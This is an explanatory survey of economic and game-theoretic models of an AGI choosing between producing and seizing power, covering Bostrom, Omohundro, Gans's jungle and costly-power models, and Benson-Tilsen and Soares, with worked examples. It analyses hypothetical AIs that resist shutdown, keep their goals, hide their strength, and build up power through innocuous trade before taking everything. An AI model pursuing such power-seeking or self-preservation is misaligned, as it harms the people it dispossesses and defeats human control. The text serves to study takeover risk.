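# Economic models of the trade-off between capability accumulation and control in artificial general intelligence

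## The choice between pursuing a goal and gaining power over others

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do almost any cognitive task a person can do. An AGI with a goal would have to decide how to use its resources, such as computing power, money and raw material. It could use them to pursue the goal directly, or it could first use them to gain power, meaning the ability to take from others and to stop others taking from it, and then pursue the goal with more resources. A few economists and game theorists have modelled this choice and its consequences for the AI and the people around it. They build mostly on older economic work about theft, war and taxation.

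The question came to economics from philosophy and computer science, where people had argued for years about AI systems that escape control while economists wrote about jobs and growth. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the dangers of very capable AI among the topics that economists have neglected. This neglect is a little odd, because both fields describe a decision-maker that assigns each outcome a utility and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The worry about AI starts from the observation that such an agent wants some things only as means, as a textbook consumer wants money only to buy the goods she ranks highly.

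### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips because its programmers made a mistake in its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the same system starts out as the manager of an ordinary factory. Nobody in the story has bad intentions, and dominating people is not part of the AI's goal. People lose everything because the AI can make paperclips from the material they are made of and live on.

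The AI also would not adopt a better goal on its own. An agent judges a proposed change to its goal by its current goal, and a paperclip maximiser can foresee that it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different goal.

A more modest goal does not obviously remove an AI's incentive to acquire resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as it gives up nothing that matters to it and has nothing better to do. Much of the economics is about what the AI would have to give up.

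The paperclip example illustrates the general claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek resources and power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this claim using the example of a chess robot in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play if it is switched off, so it ranks being switched off very low and acts to prevent it. More space, time, matter and energy would let it play more and better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and claimed that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide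 range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom also qualified the claim about resources. Acquiring them may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for doing so, or for one competing with others of similar power. He added that the strategic considerations among such rivals were not well understood.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that defenders of the instrumental convergence argument tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goal. The second is that the agent will therefore pursue power, which is a stronger claim because agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third and strongest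 claim is that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. As evidence that capable systems need not be so single-minded, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This evidence seems weak, since we learn rather little from a refusal in conversation about what an agent would do if it had the means and something to gain, but the distinction between the claims does not depend on it.

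Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the first step formally. He models an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly drawn goal and counts a position as more powerful if the agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes from it (strictly, of probability distributions over outcomes). Under several precise definitions of "wider", the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many pairs of positions cannot be ranked by power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, whereas an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, and no single measure of power serves both. The claim is most informative when near-absolute power is within reach, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position for every such agent. It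 is much less informative in a crowded world where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options.

Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power, in his sense, without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion from the others, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

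The economic models assume the rivalry, and most also assume an AI with one goal and no scruples, so they do not address Thorstad's doubt that such an AI will exist. They can be used to work out how much power an agent of this kind would seek, given what it must give up to gain power and what that power brings in.

### Production and appropriation

Economists have long distinguished between two uses of resources. Production turns what an agent holds into what it wants, while appropriation takes what others hold without their consent. F. Y. Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested action may be called contract when those affected consent and war when they do not, and Vilfredo Pareto distinguished production from appropriation in 1906. The profession then developed the theory of contract and largely neglected war. Gans (2018) argues in a short essay, *AI and the paperclip problem*, that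 the usual models therefore do not suit a superintelligent AI, because they presume that everybody finds it advantageous to take part in the market.

A smaller tradition does model taking from others. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, trace it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1954. They define conflict as a situation in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, such as the arms of two hostile states or the lawyers on two sides of a case. In a factory, by contrast, one input normally makes the others more useful. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, argues that production and exchange increase total wealth, while appropriation only redistributes it and uses some of it up in the struggle. An agent that can do both has to balance them at the margin.

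In the paperclip story, the AI also needs both abilities, each of which takes resources to acquire. In a November 2017 post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans observed that the AI must be able to turn all sorts of material into paperclips and, separately, to take that material from the people who have it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that an AI holds 100 units of metal, its neighbours hold 150 between them, and one unit makes one paperclip. The AI can spend some of its metal on the means to take theirs. It goes after the easiest targets first, so each extra unit spent brings in less than the last. If spending g units brings in 12√g units, the AI can make 100 − g + 12√g paperclips.

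| Spent on power (g) | Left of its own stock | Taken from neighbours | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 91 | 36 | 127 |
| 25 | 75 | 60 | 135 |
| 36 | 64 | 72 | 136 |
| 49 | 51 | 84 | 135 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The AI does best by spending 36 units on power. At the margin, each unit spent on power brings in 6/√g units, where g is the amount spent. At g = 36 this equals one, which is what the unit would have been worth as a paperclip. Below that level, spending another unit on power gains more than one unit, and above it, less. This result doesn't depend on the AI valuing power for its own sake. The AI ends up 36 paperclips better off and its neighbours lose 72 units, with the difference of 36 used up in taking those units from them.

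Now suppose the AI becomes better at its job, so that each unit of metal yields two paperclips. The best amount to spend on power is still 36, because a stolen unit of metal has also doubled in value. The result changes if the neighbours hold finished paperclips instead of metal and the AI steals those. Each unit diverted from production then means two fewer paperclips, while the stolen paperclips are worth no more than before, so the best amount to spend on power falls to 9. Whether greater productive ability leads an agent to spend less on power therefore depends on what there is to steal.

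### The control problem as a problem of delegation

The control problem arises when an agent switches on another agent, such as an AI, that has different interests and greater power. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) states this problem as a set of formal conditions and treats it as an extreme form of the principal-agent problem in economics. For example, an owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to run a firm. The owner wants profit, but the manager may want a quiet life or a larger office, and knows things about the business that the owner cannot see. The standard remedies are to tie the manager's pay to profit, audit the books, and keep the right to dismiss the manager.

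Gans does not think these remedies will work for a superintelligence, because they are imperfect in theory and in practice and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. In his view, the only sure way to prevent harm by a powerful agent is to take away its agency, which here means never switching it on. He states this briefly without deriving it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A contract that still lets a manager waste two per cent of the profit is good for the owner, but one that leaves a two per cent chance of the agent taking the whole firm and everything else is very bad. The remedies also depend on somebody stronger than the manager, usually a court, and by assumption nobody is stronger than the AI. Finally, performance pay requires the owner to specify what counts as performance, but according to Gans, people cannot describe their own preferences fully enough to program them in as the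 AI's reward.

Failing to eliminate a risk is different from failing to reduce it, and people often accept reduced risks, so Gans's claim is strongest where the possible loss is total. But refusing to switch the AI on is not dependable either, since a single engineer somewhere could switch it on, as Gans concedes in the blog post. He therefore turns from how people could restrain the AI to what the AI itself would choose.

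### Equilibrium, and where the models differ

In the budget example, the neighbours did nothing to defend themselves against the AI. Suppose they can spend 15 units on a fence that halves whatever the AI takes. If the AI spends 36 on power, the fence cuts their losses from 72 to 36, so they build it. The AI now takes only 6√g by spending g on power, so its best spending drops to 9 and it takes 18. The neighbours keep the fence, because without it they would lose 36 to an AI that spends 9, and with it they lose 18 plus the 15 they spent, or 33. Neither side can now do better by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same.

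Economists call such a state an equilibrium, but it need not be fair or sensible. Both sides here would be better off if the neighbours handed over 18 units and nobody spent anything on weapons or fences, provided that each could trust the other to stop there. A simple equilibrium like this may also not exist. If the fence cost 20, the neighbours would build it when the AI spends 36 and drop it when the AI spends 9, so the two sides would keep changing their choices in response to each other. Each model of AI and power defines equilibrium to suit the moves it allows, but the test is always whether some agent could gain by acting differently.

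The models make different assumptions about power, and the example can be changed to match them. In the example, the AI used up some of its own stock to gain power, and each further gain required more. In some models power requires no resources because an agent simply has it by rank, and the models in which it does require resources differ in how fast the requirement grows. In some models people do not respond, as the neighbours at first did not, while in others they arm themselves. The AI in the example also took the neighbours' units itself. If it had to build a second AI to do this, it would be giving metal to a stronger agent with interests of its own, and it would be in the same position as the owner of the firm. The example also assumes that the neighbours' 150 units already exist. If people have to produce them each year, what the AI can take next year depends on what it leaves them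 now, unless it can do their work without them.

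## The jungle equilibrium, where the strong take what they want

The simplest assumption about power is that some agents have more of it than others and can use it without giving anything up. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) uses this assumption to model a small economy, to which Gans later added an AI. The original economy has a fixed stock of goods and a group of agents, each with preferences over bundles of goods and a limit on how much it can consume. The agents are ranked by strength, with no ties, and everybody knows the ranking. An agent can take anything from a weaker agent but nothing from a stronger one.

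Nobody fights in this economy, because the weaker agent knows that it would lose. In *A jungle*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2020) describe a person who takes over a weaker person's house just by turning up. Strength need not be physical. Piccione and Rubinstein mention charm and the seniority that gets someone the best space in the office car park.

A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants anything it is strong enough to take. More exactly, no agent can form a bundle it prefers, within its consumption limit, by combining its own goods with either those of one weaker agent or those nobody holds.

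### Three agents and three houses

Suppose that Anna is stronger than Ben, Ben is stronger than Carla, and each of them can live in only one of three houses.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (strongest) | Lake | Hill | Road |
| Ben | Lake | Road | Hill |
| Carla (weakest) | Road | Lake | Hill |

We can find the equilibrium by having the three agents choose in order of strength. Anna takes the lake house. Ben wanted it too but cannot take it from her, so he takes the road house. Carla is left with the hill house, her last choice, because the occupants of the other two are both stronger than she is. The same procedure always produces an equilibrium, however many agents there are, because each one picks the best of what the stronger agents have left and cannot take anything it prefers from them.

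This example also has only one equilibrium. If Anna lived anywhere but the lake house, she would take the lake house from whoever was in it. With Anna there, Ben would take the road house if he did not already have it, and Carla would get what remains. The argument works only if each person has a strict order of preference, with no two houses equally good.

People can reach this equilibrium without queuing by strength. In *No Prices No Games!*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) describe a process in which everyone starts out homeless. At each stage, every homeless person goes to their favorite house among those that are empty or have a weaker occupant, and the strongest arrival at each house gets it. For example, suppose Anna and Ben both go to the lake house, while Carla moves into the road house. Anna is stronger than Ben, so she gets the lake house. Ben then evicts Carla from the road house,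 and she settles for the hill house. Richter and Rubinstein prove that this process reaches the equilibrium in at most as many stages as there are people.

The equilibrium is also efficient in the economists' sense, meaning that no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Anna has her favourite house, so moving her would make her worse off. Ben has the house he prefers of the other two, so he must stay as well, which leaves Carla with nowhere else to go. But an efficient outcome need not be fair. If the order of strength were reversed, Carla would get the road house, Ben the lake house and Anna the hill house. That allocation is also efficient, and both Ben and Carla prefer it.

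### The parallel with markets

Piccione and Rubinstein designed the jungle to resemble the standard model of a market, in which people start with some property and trade at given prices. Strength plays the role in the jungle that initial property plays in the market. In one of their examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, and the people who want houses differ in how much gold they have. If Anna has more gold than Ben, and Ben has more than Carla, they buy the same houses in the market that they got by force in the jungle.

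Economists often defend markets by citing the first welfare theorem, by which a market equilibrium is efficient under standard assumptions. The jungle equilibrium is also efficient. The article ends with separate remarks by each author. In his, Rubinstein explains that he presents the model in lectures as the first class at a "University of the Jungle". He calls the article "only a rhetorical exercise", meant to bring out the message that students take from the usual course. In his view, whether a market is acceptable depends largely on whether the initial distribution of wealth is, and the same holds for the jungle and the initial distribution of power. Piccione treats the model more directly as a study of coercion.

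Rubinstein also answers the objection that markets, unlike the jungle, avoid the waste of conflict. He points out that if everybody knows who would win, the weaker side gives in, so the jungle avoids that waste too. He is right within the model, but his answer depends heavily on the ranking of strength being common knowledge. An AI's strength might be hard to judge, particularly if the AI gained from hiding it.

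The jungle also differs from a market in which efficient outcomes it can reach, and this matters for AI. In a market, a government that wants a different efficient outcome can redistribute property and let people trade. In the jungle, every efficient allocation of houses is the equilibrium for some ranking of strength, but this is not true of goods that agents can divide. Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, while there are infinitely many efficient ways to divide a stock of goods among them. Most compromises that give everyone a moderate share are therefore not equilibria under any ranking.

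### What the strong leave behind

When goods are divisible, weaker agents get something only because stronger ones have limited wants. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without such limits the strongest agent would take everything. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They suggest that people who want ever more wealth want it for status or influence, which the standard market model also leaves out.

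Suppose there are 100 units of food and that four agents, from strongest to weakest, want 40, 35, 50 and 10 units. The strongest takes 40 and the next takes 35. The third gets the remaining 25 and the fourth gets nothing, although it wanted the least. If the strongest agent's appetite grew to 100, the other three would all get nothing.

The original definition lets an agent take from only one weaker agent at a time. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that this restriction can matter when goods are useful only in combination. If a strong agent wants a pair of shoes, but one weak agent holds the left shoe and another holds the right, she takes neither because a single shoe is useless to her. The allocation then counts as an equilibrium, even though robbing both would give her a pair. The paper therefore lets an agent take from any number of weaker agents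 at once. The equilibria are then exactly the allocations that result when agents choose in order of strength. Gans uses this version, which suits an AI that might need metal from one owner and electricity from another.

They also found that a strong agent may keep things it has no use for. If there are two left shoes and one right shoe, the strong agent wears one pair and gains nothing from either keeping the spare or giving it up. It is therefore an equilibrium for her to keep it, even if a weaker agent would value it. That equilibrium is inefficient, and only a gift would correct it. Limited wants therefore allow the strong to leave something for others, but do not guarantee that they will.

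### An AI in the jungle

Gans adds a single AI to a jungle of people. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and starts with f(s) units of a resource. The AI starts with none. The total, including anything that nobody holds, is X. The AI gets utility π(x; θ) from x units of the resource, where θ stands for its technology, and more of the resource never makes it worse off. His Proposition 1 is that the AI takes everything, and that no other equilibrium exists, under two conditions:

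- The AI's strength is greater than 1, so it is stronger than every human.
- ∂π(X; θ)/∂x > 0, which means that additional resources still help the AI when it already holds all of them.

Gans omits the proof as trivial. If the AI held less than X, the rest would belong to weaker agents or to nobody, and the AI would gain by taking it. Once the AI has everything, no human is strong enough to take any of it back. Even a person almost as strong as the AI would lose everything, because only the order of strength matters in the jungle.

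The condition on resources matters because an AI may have no use for some of them. A factory AI with today's technology makes paperclips from certain metals and has no use for timber or farmland. Suppose that X is 300 units and that the AI can use only 50 of them. It takes those 50 and has no reason to take the other 250, so people keep them. In a jungle, however, the strongest people would take them from the rest.

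The AI might, however, learn to make paperclips from other things. Gans models this by letting it spend θ units of resources on technology, after which it can extract r(θ) units in total. Each extra unit spent adds less than the one before. The AI has r(θ) − θ units left for paperclips, and it maximizes this by investing until r′(θ) = 1, where one more unit spent brings in exactly one more unit of resources. If the resources run out before that point, it invests just enough to reach r(θ) = X.

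Both cases can arise from similar numbers. Let r(θ) = 50 + 20√θ, so that without research the AI can use its original 50 units. The best investment is 100 units, because r′(θ) = 10/√θ equals one when θ = 100. The AI then extracts 250 units, turns 150 of them into paperclips and leaves people 50. Now make research a quarter more productive, so that r(θ) = 50 + 25√θ. The AI again invests 100 units, but this time it extracts all 300 and leaves people nothing. It would have done more research if there had been more to extract.

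Technology therefore removes the limit on the AI's wants only if research stays productive for long enough. Gans's version probably understates how far the AI would go, since the AI invests in research once and benefits from it only once. Suppose instead that 300 new units became available every year and the technology lasted two years. Even with the less productive research, the AI would then invest until it could take everything, because it would benefit from each unit of research twice.

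### When a powerful agent leaves people alone

People might still hope that a powerful AI would ignore them, especially if its goal had nothing to do with them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) work out when an agent would ignore part of its world. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Actions can use up resources and produce new ones, which the agent can then use in any region. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it values all possible states of that region equally.

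The authors call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields resources and permanently uses up none. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Suppose that the agent is indifferent to the region where people live and that a cheap lunch is available there. Suppose also that this plan ties up nothing the agent needs elsewhere, and that the resources gained would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region. The proof compares a plan that leaves the region alone with one that exploits it. The agent does better with the second plan, because it gains something elsewhere and doesn't care what happens in the region.

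An agent that cares slightly about the people's region still takes its resources. For example, an agent might be able to make 1,000 paperclips without touching the region and 1,040 with the region's resources. If the difference between the region's best and worst possible states is worth 25 paperclips to the agent, it takes the resources. If the difference is worth 60, the theorem no longer applies and the agent might leave them alone.

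An agent that cares a great deal about a region may still change it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a digit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a digit. Suppose that people want their region to stay 0101, another region reads 0000, and the agent counts only the 1s in the other region. It destroys all four of the people's digits and turns the other region into 1111. If it also values 1s in the people's region, it may keep or create some there, but it destroys nearly all the remaining digits for energy, so the people lose 0101 in either case.

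The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent able to mine the asteroids would still gain from stripping the Earth, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They consider that unlikely, because sunlight alone delivers around ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. They also argue that an AI would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

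These answers seem right for an agent that maximises a goal of this kind and can take things without using many resources. The theorems assume that it can, and the estimate of sunlight does not account for what people would do to stop it. Taking can at least use up resources in this model, whereas in the jungle it uses none. But the model includes people only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. The authors accept that the model can handle other agents only if the AI can predict the results of its actions when those agents are present.

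### Cost, resistance and coalitions

The jungle model leaves out the resources an agent would need to become strong and to use its strength. Piccione and Rubinstein defend ignoring the resources needed to use strength by pointing out that the standard market model ignores the costs of trading and of enforcing property rights. That defense is reasonable for a comparison of two simple models, but the omissions are harder to accept in a prediction about AI, since a newly activated AI would presumably have to acquire its power first.

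The weaker agents also never resist, because the ranking is certain and applies to everything. Richter and Rubinstein consider what happens without these assumptions. If the outcome of a fight were uncertain, each agent would have some probability of winning, and a weaker agent might reasonably refuse to give in. Strength might also be circular, so that one agent beats a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. This could happen if each is better than the next at two out of three relevant skills. If all three then want the whole of a single pie, there is no equilibrium, because one of the others can always take it from whoever holds it.

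Strength may also depend on what the agents are fighting over. Richter and Rubinstein show that if each house has its own ranking of the agents by strength, an equilibrium still exists, but there may be several. An AI might then be able to seize any data centre but no farms, and Gans's conclusion that it takes everything would not follow. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, similarly limit what the stronger of two agents can take by force, and let the two trade afterwards. Both can usually gain from this trade, so the allocation reached by force is rarely the final one.

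Social rules could also limit the strong. In *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021), an agent must justify a claim by some accepted criterion, such as education or wealth, before using power to enforce it. If society accepts only one criterion and it ranks everybody, strength doesn't affect who gets what. With several criteria, an equilibrium may be inefficient or may not exist. But the model assumes that the strong obey the justification rule, and people worry that a powerful AI would not.

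Finally, nobody in the jungle can form an alliance. Gans's condition compares the AI with each human separately, so an AI slightly stronger than the strongest person takes everything from eight billion people. If people could combine their strength, the AI would have to be stronger than any group that might form against it. A superintelligence might be, but an AI only a little more capable than the best humans probably would not be. Piccione and Rubinstein left this for later work, noting that the stability of alliances seemed subtle. If Anna, Ben and Carla joined forces to keep out an AI, Anna could still take whatever she liked from the other two once it had gone. The AI could also offer Anna a share of what Ben and Carla have, although she would have to trust an agent stronger than herself not to take it back.

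## When power has to be paid for

In the jungle model, Gans assumed the AI was stronger than any person. But an AI newly switched on to make paperclips would not yet know how to take things from people. In a second model, Gans therefore starts the AI at a strength of zero, level with the weakest person, and makes it spend resources to become stronger. He circulated the paper containing both models in 2018 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

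Earlier work mentioned the cost of gaining power mainly as a condition. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results, applies them only to resources that are worth more than they cost to extract. Gans's second model can be used to work out when this condition holds for an AI that has to overpower people first.

### How much power the AI buys

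As before, f(s) is what a person of strength s holds, and strengths run from 0 to 1. People are spread evenly over this range, so strength works like a percentile, and an AI with a strength of 0.7 is stronger than 70 per cent of people. Reaching strength y costs the AI c(y) units of resources. Gans assumes that this cost is convex, which means that each further step up costs at least as much as the last. Once the AI has reached strength y, it can take everything from everyone weaker at no further cost. It then has this much left for paperclips:

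∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up the holdings of everyone with strength up to y. If more resources always mean more paperclips, the AI chooses the y that maximizes this remainder. As in the earlier example with metal, its skill at making paperclips does not affect the choice.

We can find the best y by asking what a little more power would do. The AI would gain f(y), the holdings of the people it had just overtaken, and pay c′(y), the extra cost. If it stops somewhere between 0 and 1, the two must be equal:

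f(y) = c′(y)

The AI would gain from more power if f(y) were larger, and from less power if it were smaller. The equation can also hold at the worst level of power, so we have to check that the extra cost exceeds the extra gain just above y but does not exceed it just below y.

Gans's Proposition 2 concerns the case where the AI does not stop. It gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose y* = 1 and take everything:

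- (i) f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for all s, and f(1) > c′(1).
- (ii) f(s) > c′(s) for all s.

Under condition (ii), a little more power always brings in more than it costs. Condition (i) is a special case of (ii), though Gans presents them as alternatives, so only (ii) needs to be checked. Let g(s) = f(s) − c′(s), the net gain from a little more power at strength s. The first part of (i) means that g never rises as the AI gets stronger, so g is smallest at s = 1. The second part means that g is positive at s = 1, so it is positive at every lower strength too, which is condition (ii).

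An AI that passes this test doesn't necessarily turn most of the world into paperclips. Gans points out that people lose everything because the AI uses enough resources to become the most powerful agent, and doing so could use up most of what it takes from them.

### Two societies with the same total wealth

Suppose people hold 100 units altogether and c(s) = 60s². Becoming stronger than half of all people then costs the AI 15 units, and becoming stronger than everyone costs 60. In an equal society everybody holds the same amount, so f(s) = 100. In an unequal society stronger people hold more, with f(s) = 200s, so the weaker half holds 25 units and the stronger half holds 75.

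| Strength (y) | Cost of power | Taken (equal) | Left for paperclips (equal) | Taken (unequal) | Left for paperclips (unequal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 33.8 | 75.0 | 41.3 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.83 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 69.4 | 27.8 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 40.0 |

In the equal society, the marginal gain from power is 100 per unit of strength and the marginal cost is 120y, where y is the AI's power. The two are equal at y ≈ 0.83. The AI takes about 83 units, spends 42 of them on power and has about 42 left for paperclips. The strongest sixth of the population keeps its 17 units, because overpowering these people would cost the AI 18.

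Taking everything would still leave the AI with 40 units, far more than the nothing it started with. But an action can be better than one alternative without being the best available, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes in its discussion of instrumental behaviour. Anyone who compared total seizure only with having no power would therefore make the wrong prediction about this society.

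In the unequal society, the marginal benefit of power is 200s and the marginal cost is 120s, so the AI gains from more power at every level above zero. At zero, both are zero, which does not affect the result. The AI goes to full strength, takes all 100 units, spends 60 and has 40 left. Condition (i) fails because f′ is 200 and c″ is only 120, so the AI's incentive to gain more power grows as it becomes stronger.

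Both societies have the same total resources and the same cost of power, so the difference must come from how the resources are distributed. Overtaking the strongest one per cent of people costs the AI about 1.2 units. These people hold 1 unit in the equal society and almost 2 in the unequal one, so the AI gains from robbing them only in the unequal society. Being hard to overpower protects people only if they hold less than it would cost the AI to overtake them.

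Wealth and strength often go together, partly because the wealthy can pay for protection, so the unequal society is probably more realistic. The AI's behaviour also changes more abruptly there. Suppose that power costs ks², and that k falls as the AI becomes more capable. In the equal society, the AI takes 25 units when k is 200, 50 when k is 100, and everything once k falls to 50. In the unequal society, the remainder is (100 − k)y², so the AI seeks no power while k is above 100 and takes everything once k falls below 100. People in the equal society might notice the thefts growing as k fell, but people in the unequal society would see no thefts before the AI took everything.

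The AI can also gain less power yet take more from people. If weaker people held more, with f(s) = 200(1 − s), the AI would stop at a strength of only 0.625 but take 86 units, slightly more than in the equal society, because the first people it overtook would be the richest.

### Starting with nothing

These calculations allow the AI to pay for its power with what the power later brings in. But Gans's AI begins with no resources, so it has to rob the weak before it can afford power over the strong. He therefore adds what might be called a bootstrapping condition, which must hold at every strength y that the AI passes through:

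∫₀^y f(s) ds > c(y + dy)

Here dy is the next small step. The left side is everything the AI has taken so far, and the right side is the total cost of reaching the next level. At y = 0 the AI has taken nothing, so the first step must be free, or so nearly free that the AI can get the means elsewhere. Gans writes this condition as c(0) = 0.

If c(0) = 0 and condition (ii) holds, the AI can pay for each further small increase in power because its earlier increases have brought in more than they cost. A fixed starting cost, however, would be an obstacle. If power cost 5 + 60s² in the equal society, the AI would still end up about 37 units better off by seizing power, but it could not pay the first 5.

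With c = 60s², both societies meet the condition if the steps can be as small as the AI likes. At every strength above zero, the AI's takings of 100y or 100y² are greater than its costs of 60y². The two societies look less alike if power comes in larger steps, such as a tenth at a time:

| Strength reached | Total cost of next level | Taken so far (equal) | Taken so far (unequal) |
|---|---|---|---|
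| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 15.0 | 40 | 16 |

In the equal society, the AI needs 0.6 units from elsewhere for the first step and can then cover the later steps itself. In the unequal society, the weakest people own so little that robbing them does not cover the next step, so the AI needs up to 1.4 units of outside help until it reaches a strength of 0.4. If each step were a hundredth instead of a tenth, 0.014 units would be enough.

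Even with very small steps, c(0) = 0 does not guarantee that the AI can get started. Suppose that power in the unequal society costs 10s + 50s². Full power still costs 60 units and leaves the AI with 40, so it would choose total seizure if it could borrow. But at low strengths power now costs more than the weakest people own. At a strength of 0.1, the AI would have taken 1 unit and spent 1.5, and it would not break even until its strength reached 0.2. It therefore could not begin without resources of its own, though slightly more than half a unit would be enough for it to go on to take everything.

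Gans notes that philosophers usually have the AI get its first resources by persuading people or trading with them. In his short essay, he counts persuasion as a form of power, alongside violence. Trade is a little different because the other side normally has to agree to it. Houba and Luttens distinguish voluntary exchange from coercive trade, in which the stronger agent dictates the terms. An AI with no power cannot dictate terms, so people would have to find its first trades worthwhile. It could, for example, sell them paperclips, which is what its owner wanted from it anyway, so nobody could tell from these sales whether it meant to spend the proceeds on power.

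The AI might not even need to trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch that requires no initial resources a "free lunch". An AI whose owner gives it computing power and a budget can also start plans that do require some. The examples suggest that very little would be enough, but this is because in those examples the first gains in power require almost no resources. If the first useful amount of power required a lot of resources, people could stop the AI by withholding them. Gans sees control over resources as a key to limiting harm from AI, and he connects this with proposals to bar AIs from owning property.

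### What the model leaves out

Nobody in this model responds to the AI. In the jungle, anyone can take from a weaker agent, but here Gans applies this rule only to what the AI takes from people. When the AI has reached a strength of 0.4, 60 per cent of people are strong enough to take what it has stolen. In the equal society, the point where the AI stops is not a jungle equilibrium, because the strongest sixth of the population could take the 42 units it has left, unless it has already made them into paperclips that nobody else wants.

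Leaving out theft from the AI overstates how easily it could become powerful, because people could take some of its gains along the way. It also understates how much the AI would want to surpass the strongest person. An AI that reached 0.83 would have 42 units that somebody could take. By going just past the strongest person, it would give up less than two of those units, and nobody could take the remaining 40 or so.

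Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, study a jungle in which stronger agents do rob thieves. Each agent's rank is fixed, and the cost of stealing rises faster the more an agent steals, so a strong agent may take only part of what weaker agents have. Gans's AI, by contrast, pays for its rank and then takes everything from those below it and nothing from those above. Anderlini and colleagues also assume that robbing an agent costs less if that agent has stolen a lot, since goods that can be stolen and stored can be stolen again.

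In one of their examples, a middle agent and a weak one start with 100 units each and can raise this to 110 each by cooperating. A third agent, stronger than both, then takes 40 from each, leaving them with 70 each. If the middle agent instead uses up 60 units to steal 80 from the weak one, it has 120, and the strongest agent robs it alone and takes everything. The middle agent therefore prefers to cooperate. A moderately powerful AI might similarly refrain from theft because the stolen resources would make it worth robbing for a stronger state.

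But a thief could also spend its gains on defence, which Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their model. Gans's AI spends its gains on power as it goes. Whether its early thefts would make it a target or too strong to attack depends on how quickly it could turn what it took into strength. People might also arm themselves before the AI took anything, which would raise c(y). Leaving this out overstates how much the AI takes.

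The model also assumes that the AI's thefts always succeed, which makes seizure look more attractive than it would be if they could fail. Suppose instead that each theft succeeds with probability p and that the AI pays for its power either way. In the equal society, its best strength falls from 0.83 to 0.83p. With p = 0.6, it stops at 0.5, takes 30 units on average and spends 15. In the unequal society, the average remainder is (100p − 60)y², so the AI seeks no power at all when p is below 0.6. People might also switch the AI off after a failed theft. An AI that could earn income through honest trade would then lose that income, but Gans's AI has none.

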